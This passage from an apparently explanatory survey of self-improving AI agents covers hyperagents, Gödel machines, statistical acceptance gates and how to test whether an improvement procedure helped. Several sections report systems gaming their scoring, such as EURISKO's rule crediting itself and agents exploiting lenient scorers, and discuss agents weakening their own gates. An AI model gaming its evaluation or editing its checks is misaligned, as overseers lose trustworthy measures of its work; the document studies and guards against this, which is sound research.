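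### Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that step editable too. A *hyperagent* is one Python program with two parts. The *task agent* performs the task, and the *meta agent* changes the program, including its own code. Because the system can improve the meta agent directly, it no longer relies on better task performance to make it better at self-modification.

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model. Its meta agent receives the location of earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

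The system keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and chooses parents at random with weights

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the hyperagent's score, *m* is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds three hyperagents with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so *m* is 0.6. If they have three children, one child and none, their chances of selection are 26%, 36% and 38%. The weakest is the likeliest parent because nobody has tried it yet. The formula counts children but ignores how good they are, so it doesn't use meta-productivity at all.

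The main experiment covered two jobs at once. In paper review, the task agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, the agent writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds.

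| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The contrast between 0.710 and 0.0 in paper review is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. Guessing would have scored about 0.5. One intermediate version accepted 99% of the papers and got 49% right. Much of the gain therefore came from producing answers that the scoring program could read. The fixed meta agent usually failed to do even that in 100 rounds, which makes it a very weak baseline. An engineer might have closed much of the gap by adding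 one line about the answer format.

The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger baseline. Hyperagents scored higher on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, this is weak evidence either way. The test that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used can find a significant difference between five pairs of runs only if one method scores higher in every pair. The editable meta agent seems to have done about as well as the engineers who rewrote the prompt by hand, and possibly better. Matching the engineers would already be useful to a company with many different kinds of work.

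In robot training, the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on rewards for height alone, which teach the robot to stand tall and stay still, a behaviour that scores 0.348. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

The editable meta agent brought no advantage on Polyglot, where the assumption behind the older Darwin Gödel Machine is most plausible. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

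### Moving the meta agent to a new job

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured the meta agent's own improvement separately, with *improvement@k*, or imp@*k*. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to *k* new task agents from a given starting one, and calculate

imp@*k* = score of the best new task agent − score of the starting task agent

They use validation tasks to pick the best agent and separate test tasks to score it. The measure resembles *J*₁, except that it counts only the best of *k* attempts.

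The new job was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot training, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most on it. Gains made in fewer generations counted for more, so a gain of 10 points counted as 6 in a child and 3.6 in a grandchild. The researchers then transferred both parts of the hyperagent, only one, or neither, and ran each combination for 50 rounds.

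| Transferred part | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Transferring the meta agent alone gave almost the whole benefit. This is strong evidence that it had become better at improving task agents, because it had never encountered the grading task and the other conditions were the same. Hand-customised versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, transferred in a similar way, had a median imp@50 of zero.

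It is less clear how general the new ability is. The starting agent again scored 0.0 because of its answer format, so a meta agent that had learned to look for such faults would have a large advantage. But fixing the format can't be the whole explanation, since the result is close to the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed for this benchmark. A more informative test would compare the old and new meta agents when both start from a task agent whose answers the scoring program can already read.

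The code of the transferred meta agents helps to explain their success. The original meta agent could look at earlier results but had no instructions for using them. Later versions summarised those results before making a change, kept a history of scores, and wrote notes for their successors. In one note, a meta agent recorded that version 55 was too harsh on papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later edit had over-corrected, so that version 66 accepted 94% of papers. Some meta agents also planned around the number of rounds left, making bold changes early and cautious ones near the end. Li and colleagues built a record of past changes into HiSME by hand, whereas these meta agents created one themselves.

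Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves on the grading task. After 200 rounds the median score was 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that began with the original hyperagent, and the difference wasn't significant. The frozen meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. Earlier experience therefore seems to have helped the hyperagents improve faster at first, but there is little sign that it raised their final scores.

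Another run paired a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, so the task agent was good from the start. Accuracy on the 100 test tasks rose from 67% to 70%, a gain of three tasks. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are much smaller than those that started from zero. There was no matching run with the original meta agent, so we can't tell what the transfer contributed.

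### What stays fixed

A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory and control code, but not the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments it also couldn't change how the system chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that every working system has some fixed parts, even if only its hardware and its objective, but they claim that hyperagents leave much less fixed.

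In another test, of five runs, the system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest hyperagent could rewrite the selection method. In every run, the system soon came up with a version of a well-known rule that gives extra weight to options with few trials. The median score, averaged over paper review and robot training, was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable method and 0.532 with the fixed, human-written formula. None of the differences was significant, but the order gives no reason to think that making a component editable improves it. A good fixed component can be better than one the system has to discover alongside its other work.

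Some newer systems can also change how they are scored. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators together with its agents, because a fixed test may stop being useful as the agents improve. But a rising score can then mean either a better agent or an easier test. A booking system that could edit its own utility might give every ticket a score of 1. To find out whether more staff were getting the right flights, somebody would still need a measure that the system can't change.

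Every system built so far seems to have a fixed top level, but it can be small, and it doesn't prevent the levels below from improving. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) counts a change to the improvement mechanism as *meta-evolution* even when the controller that makes the change stays fixed. By that definition, HiSME and hyperagents both qualify. The more practical choice is which parts the system should be unable to change, and the experiments support including the scoring and any component that people already know how to design well.

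A stronger hope for self-editing systems is that each improvement to the improver will make the next one come faster. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown this. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring. They also measure progress per round, and later hyperagents can make more model calls per round than earlier ones, so faster progress per round would not by itself have shown acceleration.

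## How is the nesting kept within bounds?

Even a hyperagent works inside limits that people set, such as the fixed scoring that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used. Self-improving systems use four kinds of limit, and each prevents a different failure.

| Limit on | What it restricts | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The number of levels | Levels with too little evidence to learn from |
| Pace and size | How often, and how much, a level may change | Changes that arrive before the results of the last ones, or that nobody can trace |
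| Reach | Which parts the system may edit | Higher scores from altering the test |
| Acceptance | What a change must pass before the system keeps it | Keeping changes that only looked good |

Depth is the easiest part of the nesting to limit. Kong and colleagues stop at two levels by giving their outer loop only ordinary improvement problems to learn from, and not problems about improving an outer loop.

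In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) borrow an idea about the pace of change from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A fast loop corrects everyday disturbances, and a slow loop changes what the fast loop aims for, but only when those corrections keep failing. The paper argues that an agent that mixes the two jobs either becomes too rigid or drifts away from its goal. The argument is by analogy with older control systems, but it fits the booking example, where one wrong ticket is a reason to correct a date and a long run of them is a reason to change how the procedure writes skills. Size limits, such as HiSME's cap of five rules per component, also keep the whole set of rules short enough for a person to read.

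Most of the theory concerns acceptance, and most of the known failures concern reach.

### Proof before every change

The strictest acceptance rule is the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the machine an initial program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the utility. It looks for a new program together with a proof of this *target theorem*:

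utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on with the old one

As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine switches.

If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for something better. A proof that switching now has the higher utility therefore takes into account every alternative the search might have found later, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The proof also covers the effects on later changes, because a program that was worse at improving itself would have a lower expected utility. One proof thus covers all levels of self-improvement, so the machine needs no limit on depth. It can even replace its own proof searcher, as long as the old one has proved that the replacement is worthwhile.

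Some of these proofs could be short, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

To prove that the two-case rule is worthwhile, the machine would need axioms that describe how airlines design their forms and how a language model responds to a sentence of advice, and nobody can write such axioms. If someone wrote wrong ones, the machine could prove that a harmful change was good. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine has to pass up any improvement that it can't prove is worthwhile. It also has to pass up improvements whose proofs would take too long to find.

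### Undoing changes that did not pay

Six years earlier, *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) had described a rule that works in the opposite order, in which the learner changes itself first and checks afterwards. Before each change, the learner saves the old version on a stack, a list with the newest entry on top. From time to time, it checks whether reward has come in faster since the newest change than since the one before it. If so, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version and repeats the comparison with the next change down.

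If two changes survive, made at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, then at the time *t* of the check

*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂)

where *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*.

Suppose the booking agent earns a reward of 1 for every correct ticket. It makes change A after 100 hours, when it has booked 50 correct tickets, change B after 200 hours, when it has booked 110, and change C after 300 hours, when it has booked 180. A and B have passed every check so far. At 400 hours the total is 225, and the algorithm runs again.

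| Counting from | Correct tickets since then | Hours since then | Tickets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 225 | 400 | 0.563 |
| Change A | 175 | 300 | 0.583 |
| Change B | 115 | 200 | 0.575 |
| Change C | 45 | 100 | 0.450 |

The rate should rise from each row to the next. It falls from B to C, so the algorithm undoes C. The rate also falls from A to B, so the algorithm undoes B too. It keeps A because 0.583 is higher than 0.563.

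Undoing B was probably a mistake. In the 100 hours between B and C, the agent booked 70 correct tickets, its best stretch, but the algorithm also counts the poor results after C against B. The designers intended this, because an early change should get the credit or blame for the later changes it leads to. That suits an improvement procedure, whose value lies entirely in the changes it later produces. With only one history, however, the algorithm can't determine whether B contributed to C's failure.

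The result also depends on timing and luck. If the algorithm had run at 350 hours, with 202 correct tickets, it would have undone C and kept B. At 400 hours, it would have kept B if there had been six more correct tickets since C. A busy season would raise the number of tickets per hour and make every recent change look good.

The algorithm needs no limit on depth either. It treats learning as an action that takes time, so a slow method of learning lowers its own rate of reward, and learning to learn is subject to the same check as any other action. Schmidhuber and colleagues don't guarantee that the learner will find the best behaviour or improve at a particular rate, and a learner that never changes satisfies the rule trivially. For a travel company, the main drawback is that restoring an old version of the agent doesn't reverse wrong ticket bookings.

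### How false acceptances add up

Most current systems test a change before they keep it. Suppose the test wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time. Over 100 useless changes, it will accept five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

After 14 such tests, at least one false acceptance is more likely than not. If 20 of the 100 changes are good and the test detects 80% of those, the system keeps 16 good changes and four useless ones, so a fifth of what it keeps is useless.

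*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. The designer chooses an *error budget* δ, say 5%, to cover all the tests over the system's whole life. Test number *k* may accept a useless change with probability at most α*ₖ*, and these probabilities may not add up to more than δ. The chance of ever accepting a useless change can't exceed their sum, so it is at most δ however many tests there are, even if the tests aren't independent of one another.

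If the designer plans exactly 100 tests, each can have an equal share of 0.05%. If the number is unknown, one suitable rule is

α*ₖ* = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

which gives the first three tests 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%.

A smaller share requires stronger evidence. One of the tests that Wu, Yin and colleagues use works like a series of bets, and a simple version shows why. The old and new agents attempt the same tasks, and the test starts with a stake of 1. If only the new agent succeeds at a task, the stake grows by half. If only the old one succeeds, the stake halves. Otherwise it stays the same. When the new agent is no better, the bets are not favourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system therefore accepts the change once the stake reaches 1/α.

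| Permitted error for this test | Stake needed | Wins needed, with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shared budget) | 20 | 8 |
| 0.05% (equal share of 100 tests) | 2,000 | 19 |
| 0.0005% (100th test with shrinking shares) | 202,000 | 31 |

With a budget, 100 useless changes lead to at most 0.05 false acceptances on average instead of five. In this best case, each test then needs two to four times as many wins, but real improvements are rarely so one-sided. For a simpler test of fixed length, Wu, Yin and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of tasks. A change that raises success by ten percentage points would have an 80% chance of acceptance after about 1,800 tasks at the 5% level, or 3,200 at the 0.05% level.

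The guarantee holds only if the system fixes the candidate and the test before it sees the new evidence, counts failed and interrupted tests against the budget, and keeps the same utility throughout. It doesn't ensure that any good change will pass, since a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.

Wu, Yin and colleagues simulated what happens without a strict gate. Their simulated program adjusted its own settings for numerical integration, a workload for which they knew the true effect of every change. In each of 2,000 runs, the program considered 40 changes and kept any that did better on eight tasks. In 76.5% of the runs, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change.

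The evidence must also match what the system adopts. Scores on many tasks can be enough to certify one finished agent, but certifying the procedure that produced it requires many complete runs, because each run counts as one observation. A company might manage 1,800 simulated bookings, but it could hardly run the whole improvement procedure 1,800 times.

An error budget can also limit the *share* of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting even one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses this weaker guarantee in a gate called TRUST. Each accepted change makes the next test more lenient, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. If a 5% budget is divided equally over 100 rounds, the first test has a permitted error of 0.05%, and a test that follows four acceptances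 has 0.25%. A language model may allocate more of the budget to changes that look promising, but it can't increase the total.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a *greedy* gate, which keeps any change that scores higher than the current version. They tested both on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two models for each. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates tested, 24.8 points, so its extra caution did not reduce the final gain in these experiments. However, its guarantee covers only the average share of accepted changes that are harmful, so a single bad change could still do severe damage.

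### A gate from October 2026

*Infinity Machine* uses a simpler gate. An edit may change at most 12 files, all outside the protected part of the program. The system then tests the edited agent on two sets of tasks, only one of which the improvement process has used. On a scale from 0 to 1, neither score may fall by more than 0.03, and the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the system holds the edit for a person to review, presumably because such a large gain is often a sign of a faulty test.

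A change can pass this gate without improving anything. Suppose each set had 50 tasks and the scores were as noisy as the booking agent's, giving the difference between two versions a typical error of ten points. A change with no effect would then pass both tests about 38% of the time, and a change that lowered the success rate by five points would pass both about 18% of the time.

Permitted losses can also accumulate, because each new version becomes the standard for the next. If ten accepted changes each lower the score by 0.03, the score falls by 0.3, although every change passed the gate. Five changes that each multiply the cost by 1.5 make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. Wu, Yin and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical prediction software call this problem *bio-creep*. Occasionally comparing the agent with a much older version would reveal it.

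There is little evidence yet of how well the gate works. The system made only one gated attempt to adopt a playbook of lessons it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the playbook because it cost too much.

### How large can the set of possible agents become?

A gate checks one change at a time. But *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a long series of changes can make learning unreliable even if each one looks sensible on the available evidence.

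Their result concerns learners that choose a rule from a class of rules. The *capacity* of a class, measured by its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "reject any fare above *x* dollars" have a capacity of 1. They can accept or reject any single fare, but none of them can reject the cheaper of two fares and accept the more expensive one. A class with a very large capacity contains a rule that fits almost any past record, so a good fit is little evidence that the rule will be right about the next case.

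A class is *learnable* if some finite number of examples is always enough to come close to its best rule. More exactly, for every margin ε and every probability δ there must be a number of examples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule in the class + ε

The same number has to work whatever the source of the examples.

A learner that modifies itself can also change which class it chooses from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore combine all the classes that the learner could ever reach under its own policy for accepting changes into one large class, *G*. They prove that the guarantee survives if and only if some finite number *K* exists such that

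VC(*G*) ≤ *K*

The guarantee requires a single finite bound on the capacity of all the classes, not just a finite capacity for each one. Suppose a learner separates good offers from bad ones with a polynomial curve, and raises the degree of the polynomial by one whenever that improves the fit to its current data. A curve of degree *d* has a capacity of *d* + 1, which is finite. But if the degree can rise without limit, no single number bounds the capacity of every class, and the guarantee is lost. A fixed maximum degree restores it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this conflict between improving the current score and keeping learning possible the *utility-learning tension*.

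The theorem assumes that all training and validation examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. The learner changes one aspect of itself at a time, and only when it can prove that the change raises its utility on the current evidence. The theorem accounts for the number of examples but not for computing time.

The condition holds automatically for an agent with fixed weights that changes only a text of limited length, provided that the same text and task always lead to the same answer. There are only finitely many such texts, and the capacity of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. For texts of up to 10,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound is about 156,000. The number of examples needed grows with the capacity, so the guarantee would exist but require far more bookings than the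 company will ever make. Limiting the text to 200 words lowers the bound to about 3,100.

A system can still succeed without the guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of examples, including patternless ones like those behind the no-free-lunch theorems, and real tasks are usually easier.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also describe a *Two-Gate* rule that keeps the guarantee. One gate requires the new class to stay inside a family whose capacity is capped in advance. The other requires the error on validation examples to fall by at least 2ε*ᵥ* + τ, where ε*ᵥ* is the most by which a validation score is likely to be wrong. The rule counts ε*ᵥ* twice because the old and new scores could both be wrong. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If an agent starts with an error of 50%, the best possible error is 10% and τ is two percentage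 points, it can accept at most 20 changes.

This rule is demanding. Leaving out constants, ε*ᵥ* is about the square root of the ratio of the capacity limit to the number of validation examples. With a limit of 100 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.1, so a change would have to lower the measured error by more than twice that, or 20 percentage points.

### When a system can influence its own judge

The Two-Gate rule works only if the gate stays intact. Wang, Dorchen and Jin warn that an agent allowed to edit the gate could raise its own utility by weakening it. A second gate could guard the first, but it would need a guard too. They acknowledge that they have not solved this regress.

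The problem arose in EURISKO more than 40 years ago. The program scored the worth of each of its rules of thumb, and rules gained worth by making valuable discoveries. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a new rule that quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat and his colleagues looked into it and found what the program's scoring had missed, which was that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) tells the same story and also describes how Lenat left the program running overnight and read its results in the morning.

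The fault was hard to fix because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. He had also hoped EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its own work, but its attempts always led to bugs.

A system can also make its evaluation unreliable without changing it, by using it too often. Suppose an outer loop tests 100 versions of an agent on the same 50 validation tasks, and each version's true success rate is 60%. The best version will score about 77% by luck alone, but it will still solve only 60% of new tasks. The problem is worse if the system reads the validation results before it writes the next version, because it can then fit its changes to those particular tasks.

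Statistical gates differ in how they handle reused data. The Statistical Gödel Machine requires fresh evidence for each candidate. The Two-Gate rule allows reuse of the validation set if the family of rules and all the thresholds are fixed before anyone looks at it. TRUST requires more evidence when it reuses tasks. People have to choose the size of that correction, and the guarantee fails if it is too small.

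An agent can also game its score by finding a way to score well without doing the job. The agents in *Infinity Machine* did this four times when a scoring program was too lenient, usually within a single round. The system therefore gives its agents one score to work with and, where a task has hidden data, judges the result by a second score that no agent sees.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, build a similar separation into a system called AEvo. One agent, or a fixed search program, produces candidate solutions. A meta-agent reads the record and edits how that search works: its code, prompts, goals, tools or notes. It also decides how many attempts the search should make before the next edit. The search and the meta-agent can submit candidates to a separate evaluator and receive results, but neither can read the evaluator's code, open its hidden test material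 or write an official score. A separate program records every candidate along with its score, trace and cost.

On command-line tasks and abstract puzzles, AEvo's scores were on average 26% higher, in relative terms, than those of the strongest competing system. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the protected evaluator's contribution. The protection stops an agent from tampering with the score, but the search can still overfit because every official result contains some information about the test.

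A fixed evaluator also keeps its own flaws. If the travel company's utility checks only whether a ticket matches the request, the agent may start buying fares that nobody can cancel, and no gate that relies on that utility will stop it. In one run of *Infinity Machine*, an agent wrote the scoring program for its own research problem, and the score rewarded the wrong direction. The system tested the scoring program on known cases, had another agent try to exploit it and had a third agent check the final result independently, but none of these checks caught the mistake.

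Letting the system repair its own evaluator would bring back EURISKO's problem, so the repair has to come from outside the loop. Wu, Yin and colleagues treat a change to the utility as a separate decision that needs its own justification, because approvals under the old utility don't carry over to the new one. If the travel company adds a penalty for fares that can't be cancelled, it must retest its current agent under the new utility before the gate can compare anything with it.

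## How can one show that the procedure itself improved?

An agent may pass every gate even if its outer loop contributed nothing. Suppose the travel company's agent booked 70% of trips correctly in January and 80% in July, while an outer loop revised the procedure. The revised procedure may have caused the rise, but the original would also have kept writing skills for those six months and might have brought the agent to 80% too. The company may have switched to a stronger language model in April, or paid for more model calls per booking. The agent may also have learned only the answer format that the scoring program expects, which explains much of the hyperagents' gain in paper review.

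### Better behaviour, better procedures and better improvers

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, define each claim about improvement by the comparison that would establish it. They write about robots, but the definitions fit any agent with scored results. Let *J*(*L*) be the score of a learner *L*, which in the booking example is the executor. *Behavioural improvement* means that the learner scores higher than before:

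*J*(*L*′) > *J*(*L*)

The rise from 70% to 80% meets this definition, whatever caused it.

A procedure *P* takes a starting learner *L*₀ and a fixed budget and produces a new learner, *P*(*L*₀). *Procedure improvement* means that a revised procedure *P*′ produces a better one:

*J*(*P*′(*L*₀)) > *J*(*P*(*L*₀))

Both procedures start from the same learner, so the agent's progress can't be mistaken for progress in the procedure. Luo and colleagues also distinguish procedure improvement from a *later-learning benefit*, in which something one learner acquired helps another. If a new booking agent learns faster with July's library of skills, the library is useful, but the procedure that wrote it may be no better than January's.

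Recursion requires more. The *improver* is whatever revises the procedure, such as the language model that rewrites HiSME's rules. It reads a record of failures *F* and returns a procedure. Let *I*₀ be the improver with its original knowledge and *I*₁ the same improver with what it has learned from earlier revisions. Writing *J* of a procedure for the score of the learner it produces from *L*₀, the first condition for recursion is

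*J*(*I*₁(*F*)) > *J*(*I*₀(*F*))

on failures that are new to both. The other condition is that the improver, once improved, helps to produce its own next improvement. To test it, *I*₁ revises itself twice, once using its acquired knowledge, which gives *S*₁, and once with that knowledge withheld, which gives *S*₀. Then

*J*(*S*₁(*F*)) > the larger of *J*(*I*₁(*F*)) and *J*(*S*₀(*F*))

Suppose procedures from *I*₀ bring the booking agent to 70 correct trips in 100, and procedures from *I*₁ bring it to 74. The first condition holds. The second also holds if *S*₁ then brings the agent to 77 and *S*₀ brings it to 75. If *S*₀ also brought it to 77, the improver would still have improved, but its earlier learning would have contributed nothing to that step.

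Luo and colleagues find support in the robotics literature for everything up to procedure improvement, but no physical study that isolates a gain from recursion. *Who Improves the Robot?* reaches a similar conclusion using its own definition of procedure improvement. The old and new procedures must start from the same system and experience, use the same budget, and show the gain across several tasks. An evaluator outside the system must score the results. For digital agents, the test that restarted HiSME with frozen rules and the test that moved a hyperagent's meta agent to a new job both compare procedures this way.

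### A fair comparison for the travel company

To test its outer loop, the company would take two copies of January's agent, both with an empty skill library. One copy would learn under January's procedure and the other under July's. Both would use the same language model and practise on the same simulated trips. The company would then score both agents on trips that neither the practice nor the outer loop had used.

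Both procedures have to stay unchanged during the comparison. If the outer loop kept revising July's rules, the final score would reflect a series of procedures, and the company couldn't tell which one was responsible for it.

Budgets that are equal in one unit can differ in another. A procedure that writes long skills might win when both copies get the same number of practice trips but lose when both get the same amount of money. The comparison should use whichever unit the company is short of.

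Even if July's procedure clearly won, its rules might contain nothing learned from bookings. The obvious check is to run the procedure again without the rules. Luo and colleagues point out that this is straightforward when the knowledge is in text or code and much harder when it is in an improver's weights. But deleting the rules also shortens the prompt, and extra text of almost any kind might help. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, controlled for the effect of extra text in a system that shows a self-editing agent which earlier changes raised or lowered the score. Their control supplied a failure record of the same length, but shuffled so that descriptions of changes no longer matched their results. They attribute the system's gain to the correct matching and not to the additional text. Kong and colleagues' instruction file, which a model rewrote without data, serves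 as a related control because it shows how much of the gain needs no experience.

Benchmarks for self-improving agents don't usually include all these controls. *RecurSciBench* (2026) lets different systems gather experience on varied scientific tasks, then tests them on new ones under a common protocol, while each keeps its native workflow. This is a fair way to choose between finished systems, but a higher score doesn't identify the better improvement procedure, because the systems can differ in much more than that procedure.

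### How many tasks would be enough?

HiSME succeeded on 76% of held-out tool-use tasks with fixed rules and 80% with its outer loop. At 78%, halfway between them, the typical chance error of a score on 50 tasks is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.059

or about six percentage points. If the two versions attempt separate sets of tasks, the number that each needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

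Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.76 and 0.80, *n* is 7.84 × 0.3424 / 0.0016, or about 1,700 tasks per version. With only 50 tasks per version, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 22 points or more, such as a rise from 67% to 89%.

Comparing the gains of successive rounds in a single run has three times the variance of a comparison from a common starting point and would take about 5,000 tasks per score.

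Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because tasks on which they agree cancel out. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version solves and *c* the share that only the old one solves. The number of tasks is then

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 8% and *c* is 4%, the gain is again four points, but about 580 tasks are enough. If the versions disagree more often, say on 14% and 10% of tasks, nearly 1,200 are needed. The benchmark category that Li and colleagues used has only 200 tasks, including those used for learning.

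Running a small test several times does little to make up for its size. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of possible tasks, always fails 14%, and solves the remaining 16% half the time, for an average of 78%. If it attempts 50 tasks once each, the typical error in the measured average is 5.9 points. Three attempts at each task lower the error to 5.4, and a thousand would lower it only to 5.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 50 tasks are in the test. Enough repetition would settle which version of the agent is better on those 50 tasks, but the company wants to know which will be better on next month's trips.

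A procedure also produces a different agent each time it runs. If those agents' scores typically differ from their average by three points, detecting a four-point difference between two procedures takes about nine complete learning runs of each, even with unlimited test tasks, and few published comparisons include that many.

### The same advice for seven executors

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, tested whether a written meta-skill makes agents better at revising their own skills. They began with 607 tasks with human-written skills and kept 103 on which the skills clearly helped stronger models more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with a skill, the model broke a requirement that the skill already stated, so missing information was seldom the cause.

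Yang and colleagues sorted these failures into four groups. Some agents never got a tool to work. Others mistook the skill's examples for the task, completed only part of a requirement, or handed in a wrong result without checking it. The meta-skill explains how to rewrite a skill to prevent each kind of failure. For example, it prescribes a single line for an unmet requirement, giving an action, its target and a condition for completion. People wrote the meta-skill with help from Claude Opus 5, and it stayed fixed throughout.

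In the main test, each of seven models attempted a task, read its own trace and the checker's output, and revised the skill before trying again. Each model went through five rounds with the meta-skill and five without it, starting from the same skills.

| Executor | Original skills | Round 5 without meta-skill | Round 5 with meta-skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
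| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.366 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.046 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.612 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.582 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.020 |

Each model ran each round only once, so no single gap means much. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.029 with the original skills in an earlier experiment and 0.104 in this one, a difference larger than any gap in the table. With the meta-skill, only Qwen3.6-flash and Qwen3.5-27B improved in every round. Qwen3.5-plus scored ten points higher with the meta-skill than without it in round 3, but less than one point higher in round 4.

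The agreement between models is more convincing. If the meta-skill made no difference and the runs were independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all seven gaps had the same sign. The version with the meta-skill was ahead in 34 of the 35 comparisons over the five rounds, though the rounds of one model are not independent.

This is good evidence of a better procedure on these 103 tasks. But Yang and colleagues had built the meta-skill from three of the models' failures on the same tasks. The agents had also read the checker's output for the tasks they were retrying, so the scores don't show how the revised skills would do elsewhere. For example, one skill that finally passed a spreadsheet task named the exact cells to fill in.

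The meta-skill also depended on traces. Three models, whose failures had shaped the meta-skill, used it to rewrite skills without seeing any traces, and their average fell from 0.294 to 0.271. A much stronger model, Kimi-K3, raised the average to 0.387, also without traces. More than half of that gain disappeared when a one-sentence instruction replaced the meta-skill.

### Search code that may not have mattered

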